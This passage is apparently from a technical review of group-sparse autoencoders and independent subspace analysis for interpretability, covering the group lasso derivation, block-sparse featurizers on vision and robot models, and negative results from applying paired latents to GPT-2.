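The penalty follows from the choice of $G$. One option that Hyvärinen and Hoyer proposed is $G(y)=-\alpha\sqrt{y}+\beta$, under which the density falls exponentially with a group's length. Write $z_g$ for the latents in group $g$ of an autoencoder's code. The negative log of this prior is $\alpha\sum_g\lVert z_g\rVert_2$ plus a constant. Adding Gaussian reconstruction noise of variance $\sigma^2$, as in the derivation of the L1 penalty, gives

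$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-Dz\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_g\lVert z_g\rVert_2,\qquad \lambda=2\sigma^2\alpha .$$

The sum of lengths is the group lasso penalty, which *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) credits to Yuan and Lin (2006). It behaves like an L1 penalty between groups and like a Euclidean length within each group.

The penalty on two latents of size 1 is $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\approx1.41$ if they are in the same group and $1+1=2$ if they are in separate groups. The difference in added penalty is proportionally larger when the second latent is small. If one latent already has size 1, raising another from zero to 0.1 adds 0.1 to the penalty if it is in a separate group, but only 0.005 if it is in the same group. Activating a group therefore raises the penalty substantially, while using its remaining latents adds little. As a result, the penalty sets whole groups to zero but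 hardly encourages sparsity inside an active group.

This removes the incentive to tile that Dalili and Mahdavi identified in the L1 penalty. In the earlier example of an activation at 45° on a circle, adding a third direction to two perpendicular ones reduced the loss from 0.131 to 0.095. If the two perpendicular latents form a group, their loss is 0.095 at every angle without a third direction. The group penalty shortens the reconstruction by $\lambda$, leaving a residual of length $\lambda$ in the activation's direction. A new unit-length direction in its own group can reduce the reconstruction term at a rate of at most $\lambda$, and its own penalty cancels that reduction.

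The argument doesn't cover spare latents inside the same group. If a group contains two copies of one decoder direction, a latent of size $a$ can split into two of size $a/2$, which reduces the length from $a$ to about $0.71a$ without changing the reconstruction. A group with more latents than its feature has dimensions can lower its penalty this way. Requiring the decoder directions in a group to be perpendicular prevents this.

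The prior also fits large groups poorly. If a group of $b$ latents has density proportional to $e^{-\alpha\lVert z_g\rVert}$, its length has mean $b/\alpha$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{b}/\alpha$, because there is more volume further from zero. For 16 latents, the standard deviation is a quarter of the mean, so a group drawn from the prior is almost never near zero. The prior therefore does not describe a 16-dimensional feature that is usually absent, even though the most probable code can still contain many inactive groups. Fel and colleagues instead start from a prior that sets each group exactly to zero with some probability, which leads to a penalty on the number of active groups.

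### The subspace and the basis inside it

ISA can identify a subspace but not a particular set of axes within it. Szabó and Lőrincz (2006), in *Real and Complex Independent Subspace Analysis by Generalized Variance*, state that the groups can be recovered only up to their order and an invertible transformation within each. Such a transformation changes a group's components and the matching columns of $A$, but leaves their product and the independence between groups unchanged. Whitening, which rescales the data so that its dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, narrows the ambiguity within a group to rotations and reflections.

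The group lasso is also unchanged by rotation within a group. For any rotation $Q$, $D_gz_g=(D_gQ^\top)(Qz_g)$, and $Qz_g$ has the same length as $z_g$. Fel and colleagues argue that a penalty on a feature must have this property, since the choice of axes is not part of the feature. It therefore makes little sense to inspect a group's latents one at a time. On the weekday circle, one training run might put an axis through Monday and another between Monday and Tuesday. The useful quantities are the length of $z_g$, which shows whether the feature is present, and the position of the group's contribution within the subspace.

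Rotation invariance is a drawback when the grouping is wrong. If two unrelated one-dimensional features end up in the same group, the penalty is the same for their own axes as for any rotation of them, so each latent may respond to a mixture of features that a plain SAE might have separated.

Szabó and Lőrincz avoid part of this problem by running ICA first and then sorting its components into groups. This provably solves ISA under certain conditions. Their algorithm applies the nonlinear functions $\cos(s)$ and $\cos(2s)$ to the components and measures how strongly the results covary between groups. It then swaps two components from different groups whenever the swap reduces the measured dependence.

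In one test, they mixed 50 two-dimensional sources, each distributed over the shape of an English or Greek letter, into 100-dimensional observations. Although the theorem's known conditions did not cover these sources, the algorithm recovered them from 30,000 samples with an average error of 0.58%, where 0% means perfect separation. In another test, it separated three rotationally symmetric sources, and the error rose from 1.40% with 20 dimensions per source to 3.19% with 100. The method therefore works well when the observations really are an invertible mixture of independent groups of known size, which is a much easier problem than decomposing activations.

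### When few active groups determine the code

An overcomplete dictionary, one with more latents than dimensions, cannot be invertible. Many codes produce the same activation, and sparsity has to determine which one is right. Suppose that the dictionary is known and the true code has $k$ active groups of $b$ latents each. If the directions in every set of $2k$ groups are linearly independent, no other code with at most $k$ active groups can produce the same activation. The difference between two such codes would be a nonzero code with at most $2k$ active groups that the decoder maps to zero, which linear independence rules out. This condition requires the activation to have at least $2kb$ dimensions. With 768 dimensions and groups of four latents, the guarantee can cover at most 96 active groups.

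Uniqueness does not make the code easy to find. Fel and colleagues cite Eldar and Bölcskei (2009) for two results: that choosing the best set of groups is NP-hard in general, and that a stronger condition keeps the active subspaces apart. This condition, the block restricted isometry property, requires the decoder to approximately preserve the length of every code with few active groups:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert_2^2\le\lVert Dz\rVert_2^2\le(1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert_2^2 .$$

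For the same number of active latents, this condition is weaker than the corresponding one for a plain sparse code, because it applies only to sets made up of whole groups. Knowing the groups in advance rules out nearly all the alternatives that could cause confusion. For example, there are about 21 million ways to choose 3 of 500 pairs, but about $1.4\times10^{15}$ ways to choose any 6 of 1,000 latents.

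### Overlapping neighbourhoods

Groups with hard boundaries force a choice about where each one ends. Topographic ICA, the model from the 2001 paper by Hyvärinen and colleagues, replaces them with overlapping neighbourhoods. It arranges the components on a line, ring or grid and uses a function $h(i,j)$ to specify how close components $i$ and $j$ are. Nearby components tend to be active together, while those whose neighbourhoods do not overlap are independent. An approximate log-likelihood is

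$$\log \tilde L(W)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{n}G\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}h(i,j)(w_i^\top x_t)^2\Big)+T\log\lvert\det W\rvert .$$

The exact likelihood contains an integral with no closed form, so Hyvärinen and colleagues maximise this lower bound. The model reduces to ICA if $h(i,j)$ is 1 only for $i=j$, and to ISA if the indices are divided into disjoint groups and $h(i,j)$ is 1 whenever $i$ and $j$ are in the same group.

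In a small example, the latents lie on a large ring, each neighbourhood contains a latent and its two neighbours, and the penalty is the sum of the Euclidean norms of the activations in each neighbourhood. A single latent of size 1 belongs to three neighbourhoods, so the penalty is 3. For two such latents, the penalty is 4.83 if they are adjacent, 5.41 if one position separates them, and 6 if they are further apart. The reduction for activating together shrinks gradually with distance instead of ending at the edge of a group.

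Hyvärinen and colleagues applied the model to 16-by-16-pixel patches from wildlife photographs, placing 160 components on a grid whose opposite edges join. The components looked like those of ordinary ICA but formed an orderly map. With 5-by-5 neighbourhoods, the components were ordered by position and orientation, and with 3-by-3 neighbourhoods, by spatial frequency as well. A neighbourhood of five components gave a result close to ordinary ICA. The correlation between squared components fell with distance on the grid but levelled off above zero, so distant components were not fully independent, although the model assumes they are.

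The method takes the neighbourhood size as an input. In simulations with a known ring, it recovered the order only in patches when the neighbourhood was set too small. A neighbourhood somewhat larger than the true one made the algorithm converge better, which Hyvärinen and colleagues had not expected.

### A trained encoder with known groups

The recovery conditions above assume a known dictionary, whereas an autoencoder has to learn one together with its encoder. Theodosis, Tankala and colleagues (2021), in *On the convergence of group-sparse autoencoders*, study when gradient descent can do this. Their encoder multiplies the activation by the transpose of the decoder and applies a group version of ReLU:

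$$u_g=D_g^\top x,\qquad z_g=\max\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{\lVert u_g\rVert_2},\,0\right)u_g .$$

The group threshold sets a group to zero if its length is below $\lambda$, and otherwise shortens it by $\lambda$ without changing its direction. With $\lambda=1$, the pair $(3,4)$ becomes $(2.4,3.2)$. Applying the threshold to each latent separately would give $(2,3)$, which changes the direction slightly and so misplaces the activation within the subspace. The group threshold also allows negative latents, which a pair of latents needs to cover a full circle. It is the exact solution for the group lasso penalty when the decoder directions are perpendicular, so the loss can be reconstruction error alone.

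The proof requires the encoder to select the right groups. Suppose that $k$ groups are active, that their true lengths lie between $B_{\min}$ and $B_{\max}$, and that each learned group of directions is within $\delta$ of the true one. Let $c$ be the largest cosine between any direction in one true subspace and any direction in another. The response of an active group is at least $B_{\min}(1-\delta)-kB_{\max}(c+\delta)$, and that of an inactive group is at most $kB_{\max}(c+\delta)$. A threshold can separate them if

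$$B_{\min}(1-\delta)>2kB_{\max}(c+\delta).$$

(Theodosis and colleagues write this bound with the block coherence $\mu_B$, which they define as $c$ divided by the group size. The bound as printed seems to lack a factor of the group size, which matters little when groups are small.)

If the right groups are active, each step of gradient descent reduces the squared error in the dictionary by a constant factor, apart from a small remaining term. The learned directions therefore approach the true ones but may stop a short distance away. The remaining term shrinks as the number of groups grows.

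The theorem also relies on several other assumptions:

- The number of active groups is at most the logarithm of the number of input dimensions.
- Training starts close to the true dictionary, and both $\delta$ and the block coherence are at most of the order of one over that logarithm.
- The groups have a known, equal size, and the decoder directions in each are perpendicular.
- All groups are equally likely to be active, and their codes are uncorrelated.
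- There is unlimited training data.

Sparse autoencoders for language models do not meet these conditions. Even with a perfect dictionary and equal lengths, 64 active groups would require $c$ to be below 0.008, but two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a group-sparse autoencoder may still learn the right dictionary at this scale, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

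Proofs for plain sparse codes need a bound on every active latent, while the corresponding proofs for group-sparse codes need one only on the length of each group. When a point on a circle is near one axis, its coordinate on the other axis is close to zero. A threshold on individual latents tends to remove that smaller coordinate, but a threshold on the group keeps both.

Simulations by Theodosis and colleagues support this. They built 950-dimensional data from 500 groups of two directions, with three groups active at a time and strong noise. The group-sparse autoencoder came closer to the true dictionary than a plain one, and only it identified the active latents. It succeeded even though its starting directions had an average correlation of only about 0.15 with the true ones, much less than the theorem assumes. But both networks started from a distorted copy of the true dictionary, not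 at random, and the group-sparse network had the correct group size built in.

They also trained both kinds of autoencoder with 160 latents on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The elements of the plain dictionary looked like pen strokes, while those of the group-sparse dictionary, which had ten groups of 16, looked like whole digits. Clustering the group-sparse codes with k-means assigned 74.5% of test images to the right digit, compared with 54.1% for the plain codes and 54.5% for the raw pixels. Training used no labels, but choosing ten groups relied on knowing that there are ten digits, and a researcher would not know the equivalent number for a language model.

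### ICA and ISA on language models

Classical ISA cannot directly replace a sparse autoencoder. Its likelihood contains the determinant of $W$, which exists only for a square matrix, so ISA can have no more components than the data have dimensions. For the 768-dimensional activations of GPT-2 Small, the limit is 384 planes. If the superposition hypothesis is right, GPT-2 Small represents far more features than this. In an autoencoder, the reconstruction error and the fixed length of the decoder directions serve the same purpose as the determinant, and the dictionary can be any size. ISA also has no mechanism for setting groups exactly to zero, since its code is $Wx$.

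Group size is a further obstacle, because Szabó and Lőrincz's algorithm assumes that all subspaces have the same known dimension. If each group has four components but the true features are independent planes, every way of pairing the planes fits the model equally well. Scale is less clearly an obstacle. Their tests stopped at a few hundred dimensions, but researchers have since run ICA on larger activations.

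Barez and colleagues note that early studies of ICA on network activations found no gain in interpretability over SAEs. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, attribute much of this to the software. A few tokens have extremely large activations, and a few components that never stabilise can make the standard algorithm reject a whole layer. Liu and Han divide each activation by its length before fitting and accept a layer once 95% of its components have stabilised. If too few stabilise, they halve the number of components and try again. On a million activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, scaling the activations and relaxing the acceptance rule raised the number of usable layers from 2 to 10 out of 12.

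They fitted the same procedure to Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. On SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, ICA was competitive with public SAEs at detecting concepts from a few components. It outperformed them at selectively disrupting a concept when a small or moderate number of components were changed. It also needed far less data than the Gemma Scope SAEs, which were each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. ICA directions often responded strongly across a set of related tokens, while SAE latents tended to respond to isolated ones. Liu and Han present ICA as a first look at a model that needs few resources, and as a complement to SAEs rather than a replacement.

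These results show that a method based on independence can find useful directions in language models, but ICA treats each direction as a separate unit. *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025) also uses a form of ICA, borrowed from brain imaging, to find sets of neurons that work together so that pruning can preserve them, but each set corresponds to one independent source rather than a subspace with its own coordinates.

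None of these studies reports a test of ISA itself on language-model activations, though one may exist elsewhere. An obvious test would be to apply Szabó and Lőrincz's two-step method to Liu and Han's components. The 768 components form about 295,000 pairs, few enough to compare. This test could show whether ICA splits the weekday plane into two dependent components, but it could not find more features than the activations have dimensions.

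## Block-sparse featurizers for vision models

Unlike classical ISA, an autoencoder that selects whole groups of latents can have a dictionary of any size and can set groups exactly to zero. Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities developed three such autoencoders, which they call block-sparse featurizers (BSFs), and trained them on vision models. A block is a group of latents.

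### Activations as sums of points on manifolds

The design rests on a model from Bhalla and colleagues, in which an activation is a sum of points, each on a different manifold:

$$x=\sum_{g\in S} m_g,\qquad m_g\in\mathcal{M}_g .$$

Here $S$ is the small set of features present in the input. For example, the activation for an image patch showing a rabbit's ear in sunlight might combine a point on a manifold of rabbit ears with a point on a manifold of lighting conditions. Explaining the activation means finding which manifolds contribute and where the point lies on each. Only a few manifolds should contribute at once, but we have no reason to expect a point's coordinates on its manifold to be mostly zero. Sparsity therefore makes sense for the choice of manifolds but not for the coordinates, and a penalty on individual latents imposes it on both.

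Fel and colleagues also assume that each manifold lies in a subspace of $b$ dimensions, where $b$ is much smaller than the activation's dimension. This is restrictive because even a single curve can wind through hundreds of dimensions. They expect trained networks to satisfy the assumption because large subspaces would overlap, and features present at the same time would interfere. Under this assumption, $m_g=D_gz_g$, where the columns of $D_g$ are $b$ perpendicular decoder directions of length one and $z_g$ contains the point's coordinates.

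They present the model as a hypothesis about vision. They suspect that groups alone would be the wrong prior for language and video, just as single directions are the wrong prior for manifolds.

### From the prior to the objective

The prior on each group is a spike-and-slab distribution, which combines a fixed probability of being exactly zero (the spike) with a spread-out density for all other values (the slab). The derivation has four steps:

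1. A group is absent with probability $1-p$, and then $z_g=0$. With probability $p$ it is present, and $z_g$ is equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of radius $R$ and volume $V$, which gives a density of $1/V$.
2. Groups are independent, so their log probabilities add up. An absent group contributes $\log(1-p)$ and a present one $\log(p/V)$. If $n$ of the $B$ groups are present, the total is $B\log(1-p)-n\log\frac{(1-p)V}{p}$.
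3. Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate of the activation contributes $-\lVert x-Dz\rVert_2^2/2\sigma^2$, up to a constant.
4. Adding the two parts, reversing the sign, multiplying by $\sigma^2$ and dropping the constants gives the quantity that the most probable code minimises:

$$\tfrac12\lVert x-Dz\rVert_2^2+\lambda n,\qquad \lambda=\sigma^2\log\frac{(1-p)V}{p}.$$

The penalty depends only on the number of active groups, so the latents in an active group can take any values within the ball without changing the penalty. A Gaussian slab would also penalize the squared length of each active group, and a slab whose density falls exponentially with length would add the group lasso penalty.

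Suppose each group is present on one input in 32, has three latents and has a ball of radius 1. Then $V=4.19$ and $\lambda=4.87\sigma^2$. If a single group can explain part of an activation, the best code uses it only when that part is longer than $\sqrt{2\lambda}$, or about 3.1 standard deviations of the noise. This minimum is higher for rarer groups, reaching 4.1 standard deviations for a group present on one input in 1,000.

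These numbers are partly arbitrary, because step 2 compares a probability with a density, whose value depends on the unit of length. Measuring the same ball in units ten times smaller multiplies $V$ by 1,000 and raises the minimum from 3.1 to 4.9 standard deviations. Fel and colleagues also say that $\lambda$ grows with the dimension of the group, but this is true only if the radius is large enough, since the volume of a ball of radius 1 shrinks beyond five dimensions. Neither problem affects the algorithms, because none of them uses this value of $\lambda$. The derivation justifies penalizing the number of active groups, but it doesn't establish how large the penalty for each group should be.

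The prior also treats groups as independent, just as a plain SAE treats its latents. Its slab fills the whole ball, so the objective does not distinguish a circle from a solid disc or from two unrelated features that share a group. It can find the subspace that contains a manifold, but researchers have to identify the manifold's shape afterwards.

### The three variants

Finding the exact minimum would require searching through combinations of groups, so all three variants instead use an encoder that computes a vector for every group in one step. They then keep or discard each group according to the length of its vector and pass the remaining vectors through a linear decoder. They differ in which parameters they train and how they select groups.

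- The Vanilla BSF learns an encoder matrix, an encoder bias and a separate decoder. It computes $z=Wx+b_{\text{enc}}$, keeps the $k$ groups whose vectors are longest and sets the others to zero. The loss is reconstruction error. A limit on the size of each group's decoder matrix stops training from changing the lengths of the codes arbitrarily, which would distort the selection. With one latent per group, this is a TopK SAE that allows negative latents and ranks them by absolute value.
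- The Grassmannian BSF takes its name from the mathematical term for the set of all subspaces of a given dimension. It learns only the decoder and one positive number $\gamma$, which sets the overall scale. The decoder directions in each group stay perpendicular and of length one, and the encoder reuses them: $z_g=\gamma D_g^\top x$. The length of $z_g$ is therefore proportional to how much of the activation lies in the group's subspace, and the $k$ subspaces with the most are kept. Gradient steps gradually spoil the right angles, so the training code restores them every 20 steps.
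- The Group Lasso BSF has the same kind of encoder and decoder as the Vanilla version, but selects groups with the group threshold that Theodosis and colleagues studied, and learns a separate threshold for each group. The loss includes the group lasso penalty, but only while the number of active groups is above a target. That number can differ from one activation to the next.

An additional loss term helps keep groups in use during training. It takes the $k$ groups that came closest to selection and trains them to reconstruct what the selected groups missed.

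None of the variants applies ReLU inside a group, because ReLU would restrict a pair of latents to one quadrant of their plane, and the pair could not represent a circle around the origin. Fel and colleagues found that removing a similar function improved SMixAE, a related method for language models, but they also changed the method's selection rule, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from allowing negative values.

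### Reading a group

The length of $z_g$ shows how strongly a group's feature is present, and the position of $D_gz_g$ in the subspace shows which value the feature takes. Since the individual latents have no fixed meaning, Fel and colleagues collect the group's contributions $D_gz_g$ from all the patches where it is active and apply principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular axes in order of how much the contributions vary along them. They show the first three coordinates as red, green and blue, so patches with similar colours occupy similar positions on the manifold.

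In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe groups in DINOv3, a vision model from Meta that divides an image into patches. One group responds to rabbits' faces and assigns different colours to the nose and the eyes. Another responds to arches in both viaducts and churches, and its response changes smoothly from the base of an arch to its top.

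This way of reading a group has limits. Principal components are directions ordered by variance, and they may not correspond to anything a person would name. If contributions lie evenly around a circle, every direction in its plane has the same variance, so the choice of axes is again arbitrary. Length is also an unreliable sign that a feature is present when its manifold passes near the origin. If a feature's values fill a disc around zero, for example, a value near the centre looks almost the same as the feature being absent.

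### The synthetic test

To check whether groups recover manifolds, Fel and colleagues built synthetic activations from known features. They placed 128 features in 128-dimensional space, each in a random subspace. Half were line segments, and the others were circles, discs, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, helices and Swiss rolls (sheets rolled into a spiral). They scaled all the features to the same average size so that large ones would not dominate the loss. Each activation was the sum of points from four randomly chosen features, with no noise added.

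After training on 300,000 activations, they matched each feature to the group whose activity best predicted its presence. They then measured $R^2$, the share of variance in the feature's true contribution that this one group reconstructed.

| Method | Average recovery ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| Three BSF variants | 0.93–0.97 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 |
| Oracle given the true active subspaces | 0.99 |

The scoring favored the SAE. For a feature that needs three dimensions, for example, the SAE could use the three latents that fitted best, whereas a BSF had to use the group indicated by its activity. However, half of the features were line segments, for which a single decoder direction is enough, so the average doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the features that groups are meant to help with. Separate scores for lines and curved manifolds would show this.

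A larger concern is that the data follow the BSF's assumptions exactly. The features add up, lie in flat subspaces of at most three dimensions and occur independently. Fel and colleagues also report each method at its best settings from a sweep. The Vanilla version did best with four active groups, the true number of features in each activation, which a researcher would not know for a real model. The test shows that these encoders can find the right subspaces when they exist, which the prior alone does not guarantee. It is not evidence that real activations have this structure.

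Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested the Grassmannian variant on similar data. They used one fixed setting that should have suited it well, with 256 groups of three latents and four groups active. Average recovery was 0.77, compared with 0.36 for individual latents of a plain SAE with the same number of parameters. It was also 0.77 when they made some features tend to occur together. The advantage over plain SAEs held up in this independent test, but the higher scores may depend on tuning. Even in this setting, some features were split between groups.

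### What the real-model results are compared with

The true features of real activations are unknown, so the evidence from them is less direct. Only two of the five results in the table below include a numerical comparison with a plain SAE.

| Result | Model | Numerical comparison with a plain SAE | Other check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group for all curve orientations | InceptionV1 | No, only plots | Noise test for the Fourier modes |
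| Detecting image classes | DINOv3 | Yes | None |
| Smoothness of activity across an image | DINOv3 | Yes | None |
| Lighting and shadow | DINOv3 | No | Known lighting in rendered images |
| Steering generated images | SDXL | No | None |

Reconstruction error helps little in choosing between methods. On DINOv3, reconstruction improved with more groups, more active groups and larger groups for every variant Fel and colleagues used. They therefore compared description lengths, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation, and found that the Grassmannian variant needed fewer bits than a plain SAE. They also rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely to find out how accurate a reconstruction has to be. Performance on image classification and segmentation dropped little until $R^2$ fell to about 0.8, but depth estimation needed an $R^2$ of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy.

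Linear classifiers trained on the BSF codes recognised ImageNet categories better than classifiers trained directly on the activations, and did nearly as well on segmentation and depth. The codes therefore retain most of the information these tasks need, although this does not show that any single group is interpretable.

### Curve orientations in InceptionV1

InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, has neurons in its early layers that each respond to curves at a particular orientation. Nick Cammarata and colleagues described these curve detectors in 2020, and Liv Gorton later used SAEs to find detectors for orientations that no single neuron covered. Both the neurons and the SAE latents tile the circle of orientations.

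Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF with groups of 16 latents and tested it on drawings of curves rotated through 360°. One group was active at every orientation. As the orientation $\theta$ changes, this group's contribution traces a closed path, which a Fourier series divides into components that repeat at different rates:

$$m(\theta)=\bar m+\sum_{\omega\ge1}\big(a_\omega\cos\omega\theta+c_\omega\sin\omega\theta\big).$$

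For each $\omega$, the vectors $a_\omega$ and $c_\omega$ span a plane in which the path goes around $\omega$ times per full rotation of the curve. The first component accounts for 59% of the variance and distinguishes all orientations. The second, with 18%, is the same for a curve and its 180° rotation, and the third, with 12%, repeats every 120°. Some known neurons respond to two opposite orientations, and Fel and colleagues suggest that these neurons read the second component.

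A Fourier series can describe any closed path, including one distorted by noise, so they tested whether the second and third components were real. They kept the first component of the group's input, replaced the rest with random noise of equal strength, and ran the result through the same group. The second and third components then each accounted for only 0.04% of the variance. Both components also appear in the network's own response, where they account for 26% and 17% of the variance, so the BSF did not create them.

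This test rules out noise, but the second and third Fourier components may be another way of describing the narrow orientation tuning that researchers already knew about. A neuron that responds only near one orientation has a bump-shaped response, and describing a bump takes several Fourier components. A set of such neurons spread around the circle would produce these components even if the network had no separate use for them. Changing one component and observing the effect on later layers would help settle this, but Fel and colleagues did not report such an experiment.

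The main finding is that one group covers all the orientations, and this does not depend on how the Fourier components are interpreted. The paper compares the group with neurons and SAE latents only by plotting their responses, which shows the difference clearly but does not measure it. Three Fourier components can take up six dimensions, so the shape is more complicated than a circle in a plane, and a group of two or three latents could not have held all of it.

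### Class detection and smoothness in DINOv3

For the class-detection test, Fel and colleagues looked for the single group that best identified each ImageNet category. They scored detection with F1, which combines the share of detected images that belong to the category with the share of the category's images that were detected. BSFs scored higher than a plain SAE for every number of active groups, and the margin widened as the groups got larger.

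The comparison favours groups, however. The test needs one score, but a group has several latents, so the researchers used image labels to fit the direction within each group that best separated the category. A plain SAE latent has only one direction and nothing to fit, so part of the groups' lead may come from this supervised step. A better baseline would fit a classifier to as many plain SAE latents as there are in a group.

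The second test measured how smoothly activity varies across an image. For each image, the researchers took the eight most active groups or latents and mapped each one's activity on a 14-by-14 grid. They scaled the maps to equal magnitude and added up the differences between neighbouring patches. With 64 active groups, maps from groups of four were about five times smoother than those from a plain SAE with 64 active latents.

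The manifold model predicts smoother maps. As a feature's value changes from patch to patch, a tiling SAE switches between latents, while a group stays active and only its internal coordinates change. But maps can be smooth for other reasons. The length of a four-part vector tends to fluctuate less than its individual parts, and a group active everywhere in the image would have a perfectly smooth map but would give no information about the image's contents. The BSF in this comparison also had 256 active latents, four times as many as the SAE. Grouping SAE latents at random and measuring the smoothness of their combined length would show how much of the effect comes from pooling alone.

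Jerpelea and Ananthram also trained BSFs on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model that links images with text. They found that most features were spread over several groups, and they had to remove quite a few groups at once to affect a chosen feature. A group that detects a category well may therefore hold only part of the model's representation of it.

### Lighting and shadow

For lighting, Fel and colleagues could compare groups with a known physical quantity. They rendered twelve 3D models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, while moving a simulated sun around and above them. They then ranked the groups of a DINOv3 BSF by how closely their contributions followed the lighting across all twelve objects.

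One group's activity followed the amount of sunlight reaching the object, and another's followed the amount of shadow. Both groups were active for all twelve object models, so they do not depend on one object's shape. The length of the first group's code rose and fell with the true brightness at every sun height from 15° to 90°.

This is the strongest of the DINOv3 results because the renderer provides the true lighting, so the comparison doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of an image. However, the researchers chose the two groups from thousands because those groups followed the lighting in these renderings, so some agreement was inevitable. Testing the groups on objects not used in the selection would give a better estimate. Fel and colleagues show the match as curves rather than as a score. They also write that an SAE would divide lighting among many latents, but they did not run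 one on the renderings.

A group's length is usually read as the presence of its feature, but the brightness group's length also indicates the feature's value, because it follows how bright the scene is. A single SAE latent can represent a quantity that goes from low to high too, so only the variation inside the group needs several dimensions. The evidence for that variation is mainly coloured overlays.

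### Steering image generation

None of these tests shows that a model uses the manifolds. To test whether one does, Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF on the text-to-image model SDXL and changed the contribution of individual groups during generation. They prompted SDXL for a pretzel and fixed the pretzel group at a chosen value for four steps. Different values produced pretzels with different twists and knots.

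They chose values that the group had taken on real inputs, because an arbitrary point in the subspace might be far from the manifold. In a second experiment, they fitted a Kohonen map, a grid of points that bends to follow a cloud of data while keeping neighbours close together. They generated one image for each grid point. Across the grid, the brim and crown of hats changed shape gradually, as did the milk pattern and spoon position in cups of coffee. Neither axis of the grid had a clear meaning.

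The images show that changing these groups affects the output, but the evidence is almost entirely visual. Fel and colleagues did not measure how smoothly the images changed or whether their quality suffered. The prompt already asked for a pretzel, so the experiment shows how the group varies the pretzel, not whether it makes SDXL draw one. Fel and colleagues also claim that the isolated directions of an SAE cannot follow the manifold this way, but they did not test an SAE or a random subspace of the same size.

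*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) makes the missing type of comparison, but for a different kind of model. The researchers trained Vanilla BSFs with groups of three, and plain SAEs, on the same activations from MolmoAct2, a model that controls a robot using camera images and written instructions. They told the robot to pick up one object and edited a few features to make it reach for another. The table gives the effect of these edits in new scenes as a share of the effect of replacing the original activations.

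| Edited activations | BSF: groups edited (latents) | BSF: effect reproduced | SAE: latents edited | SAE: effect reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's name in the instruction | 2.2 (6.5) | 83.8% | 3.5 | 81.9% |
| Image tokens | 20.4 (61) | 84.6% | 36.3 | 97.3% |
| Token used to predict the action | 1 (3) | 99.7% | 1 | 98.2% |

If each group counts as one feature, the BSF needed fewer features for the first two kinds of edit, but it needed more latents in every case. Its edits are therefore simpler only if a person can understand a group as a single unit.

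The BSF's clearest advantage over the SAE appeared when a real robot carried out the whole task. With edits to the object's name, the robot put the substituted object in a basket in 56 of 60 trials using the BSF and 45 of 60 using the SAE. For image tokens, the SAE's edits carried over better to new scenes, so a group does not always give better control than separate directions, even for visual features.

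## Subspace units for language models

Group-sparse autoencoders have had more mixed results on language models than on vision models. In the summer of 2024, soon after finding the weekday and month circles, Engels began working with Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann on an SAE that would learn such features directly, without clustering its latents afterward. They dropped the project after three months with little success. *Negative Results on Group SAEs*, which Engels wrote almost a year later, describes what they tried.

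### Pairs of latents on synthetic circles

They started with synthetic data containing 1,600 circles in a 200-dimensional space. Each circle was the set of points $a\cos\theta+b\sin\theta$, with its own random unit vectors $a$ and $b$. Random vectors are not quite perpendicular, so the circles were slightly elliptical. Each circle had a 1% chance of appearing in a data point, so a typical data point was the sum of positions on 16 circles.

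This is a hard version of the problem because two random directions in 200 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.07, while the guarantee from Theodosis and colleagues would require cosines below about 0.03 for 16 equally strong groups.

Plain SAEs with 12,800 and 25,600 latents still found the circles. Their decoder directions lay almost exactly in the right planes, and about the right number of latents fired. However, the reconstructions recovered only about half of the variance. Four directions per plane would have been enough, but the wider SAE had roughly twice as many in each plane as the narrower one, an example of feature splitting in a setting where the true features are known.

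The researchers then divided the latents into pairs and replaced the L1 penalty with the group lasso penalty. Both latents in a pair ended up in the same plane, as intended, but they were copies of each other, because the penalty is lower for two half-strength copies than for one latent. Adding a loss term that penalizes positive dot products between the directions in a pair prevented the copying and made the directions perpendicular.

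They never solved the other problem, that several pairs settled in each plane. The ReLU was probably part of the cause, because it limits a perpendicular pair to a quarter of its circle. Two pairs that point in opposite directions along the same axes can reconstruct every point, but for half of the circle both pairs must be active, and the penalty then adds their lengths. Adding two more pairs to cover those quarters lowers the penalty. The group lasso therefore removes the incentive to add directions only if latents can take either sign.

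### Pairs of latents on GPT-2

On layer 7 of GPT-2, the paired autoencoder explained slightly more of the variance than a plain ReLU SAE with equally sparse codes, and preserved the model's predictions slightly better. The two latents in a pair often fired on the same tokens and had related meanings. The penalty rewards them for firing together, so this shows that training worked but not that the pairs were two-dimensional features. The researchers plotted activations in the planes of individual pairs and found some planes fairly interpretable, but saw little notable two-dimensional structure. Engels thinks clustering the latents of a plain SAE might well have found the same examples.

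The researchers ran a more direct test on months, which GPT-2 was known to arrange in a circle. They collected sentences ending in a month from the Pile, a large text dataset, and reconstructed the activations from only the 25 latents that responded most. Both autoencoders preserved a circle. The plain SAE's latents mostly fired on single months, while many of the paired latents fired on several neighbouring months. About half of the 25 paired latents had their partner among the 25. This suggests that some pairs had begun to learn the plane instead of individual months. But both autoencoders still needed many latents to span the month and weekday planes, although a single pair was supposed to be enough for each plane.

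The team also tried TopK selection and gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. Neither reproduced the small gain in explained variance, and TopK worked especially badly.

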